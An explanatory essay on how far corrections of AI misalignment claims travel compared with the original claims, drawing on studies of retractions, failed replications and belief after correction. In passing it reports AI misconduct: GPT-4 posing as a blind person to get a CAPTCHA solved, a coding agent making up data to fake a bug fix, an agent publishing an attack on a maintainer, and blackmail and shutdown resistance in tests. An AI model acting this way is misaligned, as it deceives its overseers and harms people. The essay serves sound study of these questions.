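# The attention gap between AI misalignment claims and their later corrections

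## What counts as a misalignment claim, a correction and an attention gap

A report that an AI system has lied, resisted shutdown or attacked a person can reach many people. Later findings about it may reach far fewer, and this difference is the attention gap.

An early case comes from the system card, a report on testing and risks, that OpenAI published for its model GPT-4 in March 2023. The card described how the model had tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and had posed as a blind person so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The New York Times later retold the episode in an article titled "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, point out two facts that seldom accompany the story. A researcher, not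 the model, suggested TaskRabbit, and the researcher did the browsing because the model could not use the web. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much hinting went on. "Seldom" is an impression, because Summerfield and colleagues did not count how many people saw either version.

Misalignment is behaviour in which an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, beyond ordinary error. Some writers define it more broadly. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts any divergence from what people intended, even a chatbot advising someone to walk to a car wash (CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*). Musheno's range starts with hallucinations and other accidents. In the middle, a model exploits a loophole, conceals information or breaks one instruction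 to satisfy another. The far end is a lasting objective incompatible with human control, which no study has shown in a deployed frontier model. The narrower definition excludes only the accidents.

In practice, the line between misalignment and incompetence is blurry. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a catalogue of incidents, lists a coding agent (an AI model that takes many actions with software tools without a person approving each one) that repeatedly announced it had fixed a bug when it had not, and then made up data to show the fix working. The first false announcement could be incompetence, but the invented data is harder to explain that way. The agent's stated reason, "so you'd stop being angry", is weak evidence of why it did this, since the same model generated that explanation.

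A misalignment claim is a public statement that an AI system showed misaligned behaviour, whether in a paper, a company report, a talk, a post or a news story. The term implies no verdict on whether the statement is true. Such claims usually bundle several assertions together, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a way to take them apart. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

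- Behavioural evidence supports a description: in a given setting, with a given method of scoring, the behaviour occurs at a certain rate.
- Functional evidence supports a statement about consequences: in a setting that resembles real use, the behaviour reliably produces some effect that matters for safety.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence supports an explanation of why the behaviour occurs, and researchers can get it only by intervening and by testing rival explanations.

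Gupta and colleagues observe that readers often take words such as "deceive" and "self-preservation" as explanations of a model's behavior when the experiment has established only a description of it. A correction can therefore refute the explanation without refuting the description, and they think the description alone can justify monitoring, follow-up studies and disclosure.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had found misaligned behaviour to be widespread. That description was based on 698 cases in 180,000 transcripts, or about four in a thousand. The same article included a caveat from the AI company Anthropic, which said it had not seen the blackmail and leaking from its own experiments in actual deployments of its model Claude. This caveat does not count as a correction because it was published with the claim.

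### Six types of correction

A correction is any later public statement that changes what the original claim supports. This definition is broader than the everyday sense, an admission of error, because later evidence sometimes shows that the first report was right or too mild.

| Type | What happens | Can it weaken the claim? | Can it confirm it? | Can it worsen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal retraction | An author or publisher withdraws a paper or news story | Yes, though the event may stand | No | No |
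| Factual correction | Someone puts a stated detail right | Yes | Yes, if the new detail removes a doubt | Yes |
| Failed replication | A repeat of the study does not find the result | Yes | No | No |
| Reanalysis | A new look at the same data or test setup offers a different explanation | Yes | In part: the behaviour may hold while the reason for it changes | Yes |
| Update by the original authors | The people who made the claim revise or extend it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
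| Reclassification | The event turns out to be of another kind | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several of these rows concern one episode from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a post attacking him. Willison (2026) shared the account on a link blog on 12 February. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story but retracted its article because the reporter had used AI and the article contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. The attack post was real. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) asked the site to explain specifically why it had retracted the article, because he feared that mentioning only standards would make readers doubt the event. He added that some already did. A retraction can thus lead readers to doubt a claim that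 nobody has withdrawn.

Shambaugh also updated the claim. Activity records showed that the agent wrote the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work, which he took as good evidence that it was running on its own. The records could not show whether its operator had told it to hit back at people who got in its way. Shambaugh thought this mattered less than many supposed, which is a fair point for the target of such an attack, but it matters a good deal for classification. An agent that attacks someone on its user's orders is doing what the user intended, which moves the event from misalignment towards misuse without making it less harmful. Reclassification can also leave almost nothing of a claim, as when the officer who told a 2023 story about a simulated military drone turning on its operator later described it as a thought experiment. It can also make a claim more serious,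 if behaviour known only from staged tests turns up in ordinary use.

Reanalysis needs the most care, because whether it makes a claim look too strong or too weak often depends on the figure the original study reported. Gupta and colleagues used different methods to rescore the same answers from models with "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow material makes a model misbehave broadly. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model judged the answers and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted. An original estimate would look inflated if it was near the top of that range and cautious if it was near the bottom.

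They also repeated two informal experiments in which researchers had trained a model on odd but harmless material. The model gave misaligned answers in 5.88% of its coherent responses after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and in 4.52% after training on toilet humour. These results confirm the informal reports, but they weaken the separate claim that such rates must come from something harmful in the training data.

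None of this makes the earlier findings false. Gupta and colleagues say that in several prominent cases their framework "supports a more conservative interpretation" and does not dismiss the results. These cases include the shutdown experiments, where a reanalysis offered ambiguous instructions as a rival explanation to self-preservation. A disputed reanalysis adds an explanation that the original experiment had not ruled out, but it does not refute the original claim. The question stays open until someone runs a test that can distinguish between the two explanations.

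### Why formal retraction is rare

Scientific journals have editors who can act against an author's wishes. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which writes guidance for journals, tells editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed, even if the authors do not cooperate. If the inquiry will take months, the editor should publish an expression of concern, which warns readers before a decision is reached. Journals often fall short of this, and some take years. When a retraction notice does appear, the Retraction Watch database records the paper's permanent identifier, the date and the reason. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) linked the database to records of online mentions to identify which citations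 came before a retraction and which came after. Studies of how much attention retractions receive depend on links of this kind.

Misalignment claims mostly appear outside journals, in company reports, preprints, forum and blog posts, conference talks and social media threads. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues reviewed the research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Much of it was in blog posts and social media threads, and as far as they could tell, none of the primary papers they cited as evidence had been through formal peer review. A company's system card has no editor who can mark it as wrong, and a talk leaves hardly any record that a correction notice could be attached to.

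Preprints come closer to a formal record. arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, treats every public version as permanent (*Submission Version Availability*). To withdraw a paper, an author creates a new version that displays the reason but has no full text, and the earlier versions stay readable (*Withdrawing an article*). Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers withdrawn in this way up to September 2024, about 40% of them for critical errors. The rate was 1.3% in machine learning and 8.0% in differential geometry. Rao and colleagues take the high rates in parts of mathematics as a sign of how hard such work is to validate. Another plausible reason is that a broken proof is a much clearer ground for withdrawal than a disputed interpretation of a model's behaviour.

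A 2025 case about the economics of AI, not misalignment, shows what can happen when an author does not act. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of an AI tool. After a confidential review, the author's university, MIT, declared that it had no confidence in the data. In a letter to arXiv, reproduced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT wrote that it understood that only authors could request withdrawal, and that it had told the author to do so but the author had not. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn anyway, and arXiv's administrators did so on 20 May 2025, four days after MIT's public statement. The withdrawal took a university with disciplinary authority over the author and two prominent economists willing to disown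 the findings in public, and few misalignment claims have anyone in that position.

The large peer-reviewed machine learning conferences, where much AI research now appears, have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach an erratum, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Position*. No one can compel authors to withdraw a paper, and they rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a conference track for "refutations and critiques", and chose that name over "reproducibility" because a result can be technically correct and repeatable but presented with a misleading interpretation. Many disputes over misalignment claims concern results of this kind.

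NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the reproducibility challenge, a long-running effort to repeat published results, would be an official conference track for the first time. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. The organisers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as highly as a confirmation, and papers must first pass review at a partner journal. The track allows corrections to be presented at the conference, but the announcement does not provide for a notice on the challenged paper, so someone who finds the original may still never learn of the dispute.

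The absence of a retraction is very weak evidence that a misalignment claim is sound, because in most of these venues nobody could have issued a retraction.

### Fewer people, or different people

Reach is the number of people exposed to a claim or a correction. Researchers usually have to estimate it from views, shares or news stories. The attention ratio is the reach of the correction divided by the reach of the original claim, so a ratio below 1 means the correction reached fewer people. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from machine learning, a critique titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises, a ratio of 0.02. They chose this example to illustrate poor visibility, so it is not a typical value, and citation counts measure how many papers cite a work rather than how many people read it.

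That ratio at least compares citations with citations. Measures of attention in different units can't be compared this way. A blog post's views cannot be divided by a number of news articles, and neither can be converted into an Altmetric score, which is a weighted count of a research paper's mentions in news, social media, blogs and policy documents. When the only figures for a claim and its correction are in different units, both can be listed side by side, but no ratio can be calculated from them.

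Even a sound ratio doesn't show whether the correction reached the people who read the claim. If a million people read the claim and a million read the correction, the ratio is 1, but the two audiences might not share a single reader. A high ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that any of the original audience saw the correction. If only 100,000 people read the correction, at most a tenth of the original audience can have seen it. A low ratio does guarantee that most of the original audience missed the correction, provided that reach counts people rather than views, since one person can account for a dozen views.

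Where a correction is published affects whether it reaches the readers of the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues note that when a critique appears only on a blog or social platform, researchers who are not active there never see it, although they may well have read the paper. A correction on the original site is more likely to reach the original readers, but the available numbers may not show whether it did. Ars Technica's statement about its retracted story drew more than 1,300 commenters, by Shambaugh's count, but that figure does not show how many of them had read the story.

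## How much attention retractions and contradicting studies receive

No large dataset appears to compare the reach of AI misalignment claims with the reach of their corrections, so the nearest measurements come from medicine and psychology. Journals in those fields publish retraction notices, and some findings have a dozen or more later studies on the same question, so researchers can track what happened to a claim after someone contradicted it. All of this work is observational, and retracted papers differ from other papers in ways that also affect how much people talk about them.

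### Attention online

*Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) compares 3,851 retracted papers from the Retraction Watch database with unretracted papers. Each retracted paper was matched with five controls from the same journal, published within two years of it, that had a similar number of authors with similar citation records. In the six months after publication, the papers that were later retracted received more mentions than the controls on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference sources such as Wikipedia. A few very popular papers account for much of this difference. On a rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, the difference remained everywhere except in the news.

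With the help of annotators, Peng and colleagues found that at most 1,196 of 42,789 tweets posted before retraction, or less than 3%, expressed doubt. Retracted papers had a larger share of these critical tweets than the controls, but they still had more mentions than the controls when critical tweets are excluded.

Most of the papers were getting little attention by the time journals retracted them. In the two months before retraction, 80.2% had no mentions, and in the last month 93.6% had none. The control papers were mentioned about as rarely by the same dates, so the silence reflected the usual decline in attention and was not evidence that people had learned of the flaws. Mentions jumped when the papers were retracted, but most were about the retraction. Excluding those, Peng and colleagues found that mentions of the findings fell no faster than before, because so few remained. They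 conclude that journals should not expect retraction to reduce online attention to bad papers.

That conclusion depends on how slowly journals retract papers. Papers retracted more than seven months after publication received a very small share of their mentions in the last month before retraction. A faster retraction would come while more people were still discussing the paper, though the study cannot show how many of them it would reach.

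These figures come from Altmetric, which recognises a paper by a link or an identifier, such as a DOI (a publisher's permanent code for an article) or an arXiv number, and combines mentions of its different versions. Altmetric's score gives a newspaper story more weight than a post on the social network Bluesky because a news story usually goes with more attention, according to Memon, West and O'Connor (2026) in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*. A few news stories can produce the same score as a great many posts.

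Altmetric misses many mentions of papers. If New Scientist tweets a link to its own story about a paper, Altmetric may not count the tweet or its retweets, because they do not contain the paper's identifier. It also generally misses New Zealand's media, as Bryony James of the University of Waikato pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* to a 2021 study. Neither the score nor the number of mentions shows whether the people who mentioned a paper believed it. A journalist who reports a retraction may link to the original article, and Altmetric then counts attention to the retraction as attention to the original.

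*Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* (Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis, 2021), the study that James was discussing, compared retracted articles directly with their retraction notices. It used articles published between 2010 and 2015 whose notices had their own DOIs. The abstract lists 3,008 pairs, but the comparison of Altmetric scores includes 3,097. There was no gap across all the pairs. The article scored higher in 1,056 pairs, the notice scored higher in 1,016, and the rest tied.

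Serghiou and colleagues found a different pattern among the 168 popular articles, which they defined as those with a score above 20. The article scored higher than its retraction notice in 156 cases and lower in 12, and the median difference was 30 points. Ten of the notices had no mentions.

James called a score of 20 an "astonishingly low bar" for popularity. Another reason to discount the result somewhat is that the pairs were picked because the article scored high, which builds part of the gap into the comparison. Picking pairs because the notice scored high would presumably show notices getting more attention. Studies of misalignment claims will have the same problem because the claims worth following are the ones that became famous, so some gap would appear even if the press treated claims and corrections identically.

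Serghiou and colleagues could subtract the attention gained after retraction for articles retracted in the year before they collected their data. Even after this subtraction, the median popular article scored 4.1 times as high as its retraction notice, which is an attention ratio of about 0.24. The middle half of the ratios ran from about 0.06 to 0.36. These figures come from few articles. In a slightly larger set of 317 recent retractions, only 17 articles had been popular before retraction.

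A larger, more recent count found a smaller difference. In *Altmetric Footprint of Retracted and Corrected Publications*, presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, Maleki, Sormanen and Holmberg analysed 37,451 records. Of the original articles, 41% had an Altmetric score above zero, compared with 32% of the retraction notices. This measure counts a single tweet the same as a thousand news stories, so it can easily hide a large gap among the items that got the most attention. Of the 1,276 correction notices, 51% scored above zero. Maleki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that retractions get more attention than corrections. This fits the totals, since there were 31,935 retraction notices, but a larger share of the correction notices scored above zero.

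### When the claim outlives its retraction

A retraction draws attention to a paper again for a while, and people may repeat its finding when they share the news. To see how often this happens, Serghiou and colleagues read the tweets about eight popular articles that journals had recently retracted. Before retraction, the median article had 17 tweets, none of them negative. Afterwards, the median was two. For five articles, every later tweet was negative, and one article had no later tweets.

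None of the tweets about the remaining two articles were negative. In one, published in JAMA Pediatrics, Wansink and colleagues concluded that branding could get schoolchildren to eat more healthy food. That paper had four tweets before its retraction and 743 after, 742 of them retweets of a single sentence suggesting that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies. The other paper, on ketamine as a fast-acting antidepressant, had 24 tweets before retraction and two after, both praising the drug.

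The retweets in the sticker case came after the retraction, but nothing in the data shows that the retraction caused them, and one account with many followers could have produced them. The case therefore doesn't show that corrections backfire, though people who worry about this often have such cases in mind. In a far larger sample, Peng and colleagues found that posts after a retraction are mostly about the retraction. False claims do sometimes revive, but this looks uncommon.

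### Newspapers

Researchers who study newspapers usually read the articles, so they can tell whether a journalist mentioned that an earlier finding had failed. In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) took the ten studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that English-language newspapers covered most in the 1990s and followed research on each question up to 2011. Later work refuted or weakened seven of the ten.

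One of the ten, published in 1996, reported that 49% of children with ADHD carried a particular variant of a dopamine receptor gene, compared with 21% of healthy children. Nineteen newspaper articles covered it. Fifteen later studies failed to confirm so large a difference, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the figures at 23% and 17%. The link is real but much smaller than first reported. Newspapers covered none of this later work.

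Newspapers ran 223 articles on the ten studies but mostly ignored the 67 related studies that came later, which received 57 articles. Of those 57, 21 covered a finding that held up, that diets high in sugar or aspartame do not change children's behaviour. Only one of the other 36 told readers that an earlier finding had weakened.

Ten studies of one disorder are a small sample, but some of the same researchers later ran a much larger test. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,723 studies of associations between a risk factor or biological marker and one of twelve diseases. Each study was part of a meta-analysis against which its result could be checked. Newspapers had covered 53 studies that were the first on their question, and all 53 reported an effect. They covered none of the 174 first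 studies in the database that found no effect.

The meta-analyses later disconfirmed 35 of the 53. A finding counted as disconfirmed if the pooled result differed on whether there was an effect or on its direction, or if the original effect was more than twice the pooled one. Some of the 35 were therefore exaggerated rather than false.

Newspapers had published 234 articles about those 35 studies. Scientists ran 503 follow-up studies, and 398 of these found no significant effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Newspapers covered one of the 398, which reported that people with ADHD had less of a certain dopamine-carrying protein in one part of the brain, where the original study had found 70% more. Three newspapers ran the story, and none mentioned the contradiction, even though The Washington Post and The Globe and Mail had both covered the original.

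Newspapers did explain one refutation. In 2003 a study in Science claimed that a gene made people more prone to depression after stressful events. Newspapers ran 50 articles on it, nine on two studies that confirmed the link, and none on eleven that failed to find it. Four articles covered a 2009 meta-analysis that rejected the claim, and all four made clear that the finding had not held up. Counted in newspaper articles, the attention ratio for this claim is 4 divided by 50, or 0.08. For the 35 disconfirmed findings together, it is 4 divided by 234, or about 0.02.

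Both ratios may be too low. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues searched only the month after each scientific publication, so they would have missed a feature that revisited the subject a year later. They would also have missed later articles that repeated the old claim, and the press kept citing the 2003 study well after 2009. They did not search for coverage of studies in journals with low impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles), because they had found none for journals just above the cut-off. That is reasonable, but the figure of one in 398 therefore rests partly on the assumption that the studies they skipped received no coverage.

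Much of the apparent bias against contradicting studies is a bias against follow-ups of any kind. Leaving aside research on diet, smoking and other habits, newspapers covered 13.1% of first studies and 1.2% of later ones, whatever the later ones found. Coverage also depends on the journal. Among 83 non-lifestyle studies in the most prestigious journals, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found no statistically significant preference for first findings, but contradicting studies tend to appear in less prestigious journals. In the ADHD research, the studies that newspapers covered came from journals with an average impact factor of 17.1, compared with 6.4 for related studies they did not cover.

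Some bias against contradicting studies remains after that. Of the 103 later studies that newspapers covered, 14 (about 14%) found no effect, compared with 43% of first studies in the database. There is little reason to expect later studies to find an effect more often than first studies.

Newspapers neglected follow-up studies, except those on habits. They covered 12.8% of first studies on habits and 9.7% of later ones, a negligible difference. Editors evidently cover a question again when readers can act on the answer.

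### Citations after a failed replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations to 80 papers whose experiments were repeated in one of three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap did not change significantly after the projects published their results. In a sample of later citations to the failed papers, 12% acknowledged the failure.

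The data end in 2019, only a year after the Nature and Science replications appeared, and many articles published that year must have been largely written before then. Two other studies with longer follow-up also found little effect. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little sign that citations adjusted after 95 replications in psychology. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) analysed 98 psychology articles and estimated that a failed replication cut citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but the drop was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication.

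These three results support each other less than they seem to, because all three draw on the same project, a mass replication of psychology experiments whose results came out in 2015. All three also have small samples. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, gathered 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations after the failure with its earlier citation trend. This avoids comparing failed papers with successful ones, which may differ in other ways. Average predicted citations fell 14%, from 24.1 to 20.8, and the decline grew over time.

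Clark and colleagues estimated that they needed about 100 papers that had failed to replicate to have a good chance of detecting the initial drop. Schafmeister and von Hippel each had slightly fewer than 100 papers in total, including those that replicated. Their weak results could well reflect the same modest effect as the 14% decline, measured in smaller samples. The cause of the decline is less certain, because psychologists grew more critical of old methods over the same years, and that alone could have reduced these papers' citations. In one alternative version of the analysis, the immediate drop disappeared but the gradual decline remained.

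In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) read the articles that cited four strongly contradicted studies, because citation counts don't show whether a citation is favourable or critical. The replications had samples 23 to 211 times as large as the original ones. After the replication of a study on facial feedback, the idea that a person's expression influences what they feel, the share of favourable citations of the original fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of unfavourable ones rose from zero to 7%. For the classic study of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, the share of favourable citations fell only slightly, from 79% to 77%.

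Only about one in five authors who cited the ego depletion study mentioned the replication. Across the four cases, 60 articles cited both the original study and its replication and still sided with the original, which can be reasonable because replications can have flaws too. Of these, 31 gave a reason. Open disagreement was therefore much rarer than silence, which leaves readers of the citing article unaware that the original has been challenged.

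Citations can fall further over a longer period, even without a retraction. Citations of John Bargh, a psychologist known for experiments on social priming (the effect of subtle cues on behaviour), have dropped to 49% of their 2014 peak, according to Replication Index's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024). The figure has no comparison group and covers one very prominent researcher, to whom the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman had written with his doubts, but it is consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that the decline grows over time.

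### Whether fame helps or hurts

Famous claims might be the easiest to correct, because many people have a reason to care. Memon and colleagues tested this idea, which came from a computer model that O'Connor had built with other colleagues in 2021. The model is a network of people who, at the start, have not heard of a certain false finding. People meet at random, and those who believe the finding can pass it on to others who have not heard of it. Once a retraction enters the network, it can spread too, but only to people who already believe the finding, on the assumption that nobody passes on the retraction of a result the listener has never heard of.

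People in the model share news only for a limited time, so some believers never hear of the retraction. If the retraction comes early, few people believe the false finding yet, so the retraction soon stops spreading while the finding continues to spread. A later retraction spreads further because it is relevant to more people. Applied to real papers, the model suggests that widely known findings should be easier to retract.

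Memon and colleagues matched 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same year, journal and field that had the same number of citations up to the retraction, then compared their citations over the next five years. The most cited papers lost the most citations, which is nearly inevitable because a paper can't lose more citations than it would have gained. The proportional loss was also larger for papers with more than 30 earlier citations than for those with one to eight. Papers with 9 to 30 did not differ significantly from either group. Highly cited papers also got more attention around the time of their retraction: each additional 100 earlier citations was associated with an Altmetric score about 17 points higher.

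This is compatible with the lopsided result for popular articles in the study by Serghiou and colleagues. Of the 168 popular articles, 59 (35%) had a notice that scored above 20, while at most a quarter of all notices scored above 9. A famous paper's retraction gets more attention than an obscure one's, but the paper itself got even more, so a well-known claim can have both a better-known correction and a wider attention gap.

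Early publicity may also help a correction reach scientists. *Bad Science* (Alabrese, 2022), a preliminary draft, compared retracted papers that newspapers or blogs had covered within two weeks of publication with retracted papers that had no such coverage. Retraction cut the citations of the publicised papers by about 30% more than those of the others, and the remaining citations were more likely to mention the retraction. The effect appeared in the natural sciences but not in the social sciences.

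According to the same draft, newspaper mentions clustered around a paper's publication and blog mentions around its retraction, and many of the blogs were specialist ones with an academic readership. A retraction can therefore reach researchers while most newspaper readers never hear of it. Combining newspaper and blog mentions in one score would hide this difference.

Another possible explanation for the neglect of retractions is that many notices offer little to report. Alabrese observes that some explain what went wrong and which conclusions to disregard, while others are brief and vague. The reason for retraction also matters. In the data that Serghiou and colleagues used, the three most common reasons were duplicate publication (15%), fake peer review (13%) and plagiarism (9%). A plagiarised result may still be correct, so the public loses little by not hearing that it was copied. But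 the most common reason among popular articles was unreliable results (20%), so this explanation is weakest for the articles with the widest attention gap. Memon and colleagues recommend that journals explain in the notice why a retraction matters to the field, which could help the notice spread, but they did not test this.

### From journals to preprints and company reports

Altmetric can track an arXiv preprint by its number, but it has no comparable way to track a talk, a social media thread or a company's system card. Researchers therefore can't calculate a ratio like Serghiou and colleagues' for misalignment claims that first appear in those places. Counting news stories by hand, as the newspaper studies did, is a better method for these claims.

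Timing is probably the largest difference. The median retracted article in the study by Serghiou and colleagues had been out for 457 days when it was retracted. Critics can sometimes rerun an AI experiment within weeks, if the prompts are public and the model is still available, and people may still be arguing about the original by then. The finding that attention runs out before the correction arrives may therefore apply less to AI. But if a company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. If a test on the model's successor then fails to reproduce the result, it is unclear whether the first result was wrong or the new model behaves differently.

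Prestige probably influences coverage of AI research too. Medical reporters rely on a few leading journals, and AI reporters have reason to watch a few leading companies in the same way, while critics of a company's report often publish on personal blogs. If newspapers neglected contradicting studies largely because of where they appeared, critics of misalignment claims are at a similar or greater disadvantage. The field also has no equivalent of the meta-analyses that Dumas-Mallet and colleagues used to call 35 findings disconfirmed. Even if it did, pooling more data would not settle a dispute over what a behaviour means.

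The studies of attention described here all concern corrections that weaken or withdraw a claim. Misalignment claims also attract corrections that confirm them or make them more serious, and coverage of the depression gene hints that these might get more attention. Newspapers ran nine articles on two confirming studies and none on eleven contradicting ones. If reporters on AI also prefer positive results, news that a model's behaviour was worse than first reported should get more coverage than news that it was milder.

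## What people believe after they see a correction

Counts of attention measure how many people a correction could have reached, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Psychologists test whether corrections change minds by telling people something false, correcting it and then asking them questions. They usually find that a correction reduces the false statement's influence without eliminating it. People go on reasoning from information they know has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

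### The warehouse fire

In the best-known demonstration, *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation of an invented warehouse fire. The students read one message per page and could not turn back.

Two groups read in the fifth message that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One group read on the next page that this was wrong and the closet had been empty, while the other read the same correction in the twelfth message. A control group read in its fifth message that the closet was empty and was never told about paint or gas.

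The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Half of the main questions were about facts from the messages, and the rest required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay.

On average, students who got the late correction referred 2.7 times to the paint and gas as if they had really been there, compared with 3.5 times for those who got the immediate correction and 1.0 times for the control group. The two corrected groups did not differ significantly. Everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction, and the pattern of inferences held when Johnson and Seifert left out the students who did not.

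The immediate group's result is surprising because earlier researchers had mostly blamed an editing problem, in which readers draw conclusions from a false statement and can't find and revise them all after a correction. Students who read the correction on the next page had hardly any conclusions to revise, so they must have drawn at least some of their inferences from the paint and gas after reading that neither was there.

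The 1992 experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a correction, so it could not show how much the correction helped. Johnson and Seifert made that comparison in 1994 and found that a correction alone did not significantly reduce references to the paint and gas. Those references fell when the messages also offered another cause, arson.

### A gap in the story or a failure of memory

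One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event's causes and effects. Without the paint and gas, nothing in the story explains the explosions. As *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes the theory, readers may prefer a complete account with a discredited part to an incomplete one. Arson would help because it supplies the missing cause.

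*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* gives a competing explanation, in which people store the false statement and its correction separately in memory and the two compete for retrieval. The effect appears when only the false statement comes to mind. A question about explosions is more likely to remind people of gas cylinders than of a police message about an empty closet. This would explain how students could ignore the correction, then recall it a few questions later when asked about it directly.

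Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran the 1994 experiment online and got results that did not fully fit either account. A correction that included the arson explanation significantly reduced references to the paint and gas in both experiments that tested it, while a correction alone did so in only two of four. However, the two kinds of correction did not differ significantly in either experiment that compared them, and those experiments had only 20 to 25 people per correction group.

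In two further experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers added people who read the correction but not the original claim. These people had no earlier story to repair, so the gap account predicts that they would not blame paint or gas. But they mentioned paint or gas about as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers suspect that people sometimes search their memory for a possible cause and forget the context in which they read it. If so, a correction may introduce the idea it is meant to remove to people who missed the original claim, although mentioning a possible cause falls short of believing it.

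### How much belief a correction removes

The warehouse fire experiment makes corrections look weaker than they usually are. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The misinformation's remaining influence after a correction was small (r = −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant.

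For a while, science looked like an exception. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) concluded from 74 research reports that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The average difference between groups was 0.19 standard deviations (d = 0.19), which was not statistically significant. It fell to 0.11 after Chan and Albarracín fixed some coding errors.

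That average combined two different measurements. Some studies compare corrected people with people who saw only the false claim, which shows how much belief the correction removed. Others compare them with people who never saw the claim, which shows how much belief is left. Chan and Albarracín counted the removed belief as positive and the remaining belief as negative, then averaged them. Simmons (2025), in *[127] Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Counting the five pounds lost as positive and the five not lost as negative gives an average of zero, even though the diet worked.

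Simmons separated the two and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of −0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), which appeared in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis had used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

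Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the combined figure. They had used "debunking" to mean eliminating a misconception, not just reducing it, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They also reread the 52 citing papers that Butler and colleagues had checked, and counted six, not 18, that called corrections ineffective. Their definition is coherent, but a reader who sees only "not successful" in the abstract could easily conclude that corrections don't work.

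Both sides agree that corrections reduce belief. Chan and Albarracín put the size of this effect at 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. This means that about 65% of people who did not see the correction would believe the claim more than the average person who did. The true effect may be smaller, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that studies of ineffective corrections tend to go unpublished.

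Other averages vary widely. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and other colleagues put the effect of corrections above 1.1, while *Fact-Checking* (2020) put the effect of fact-checks on political beliefs at 0.29. Some of this variation may come from the misinformation being tested, since *How to Unring the Bell*, by Walter and Murphy, found that real misinformation is harder to correct than misinformation invented for an experiment. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies behind them are so different. The averages support the claim that corrections usually weaken false beliefs and often don't remove them entirely, but they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a particular correction.

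### What makes a correction work better

The most consistent recommendation in this literature is to offer an alternative explanation along with the correction. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* cites two meta-analyses that support this, but adds that the misinformation's influence is rarely eliminated altogether. The 2025 review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* advises correctors to refute the claim and supply an explanation that fills the gap it leaves.

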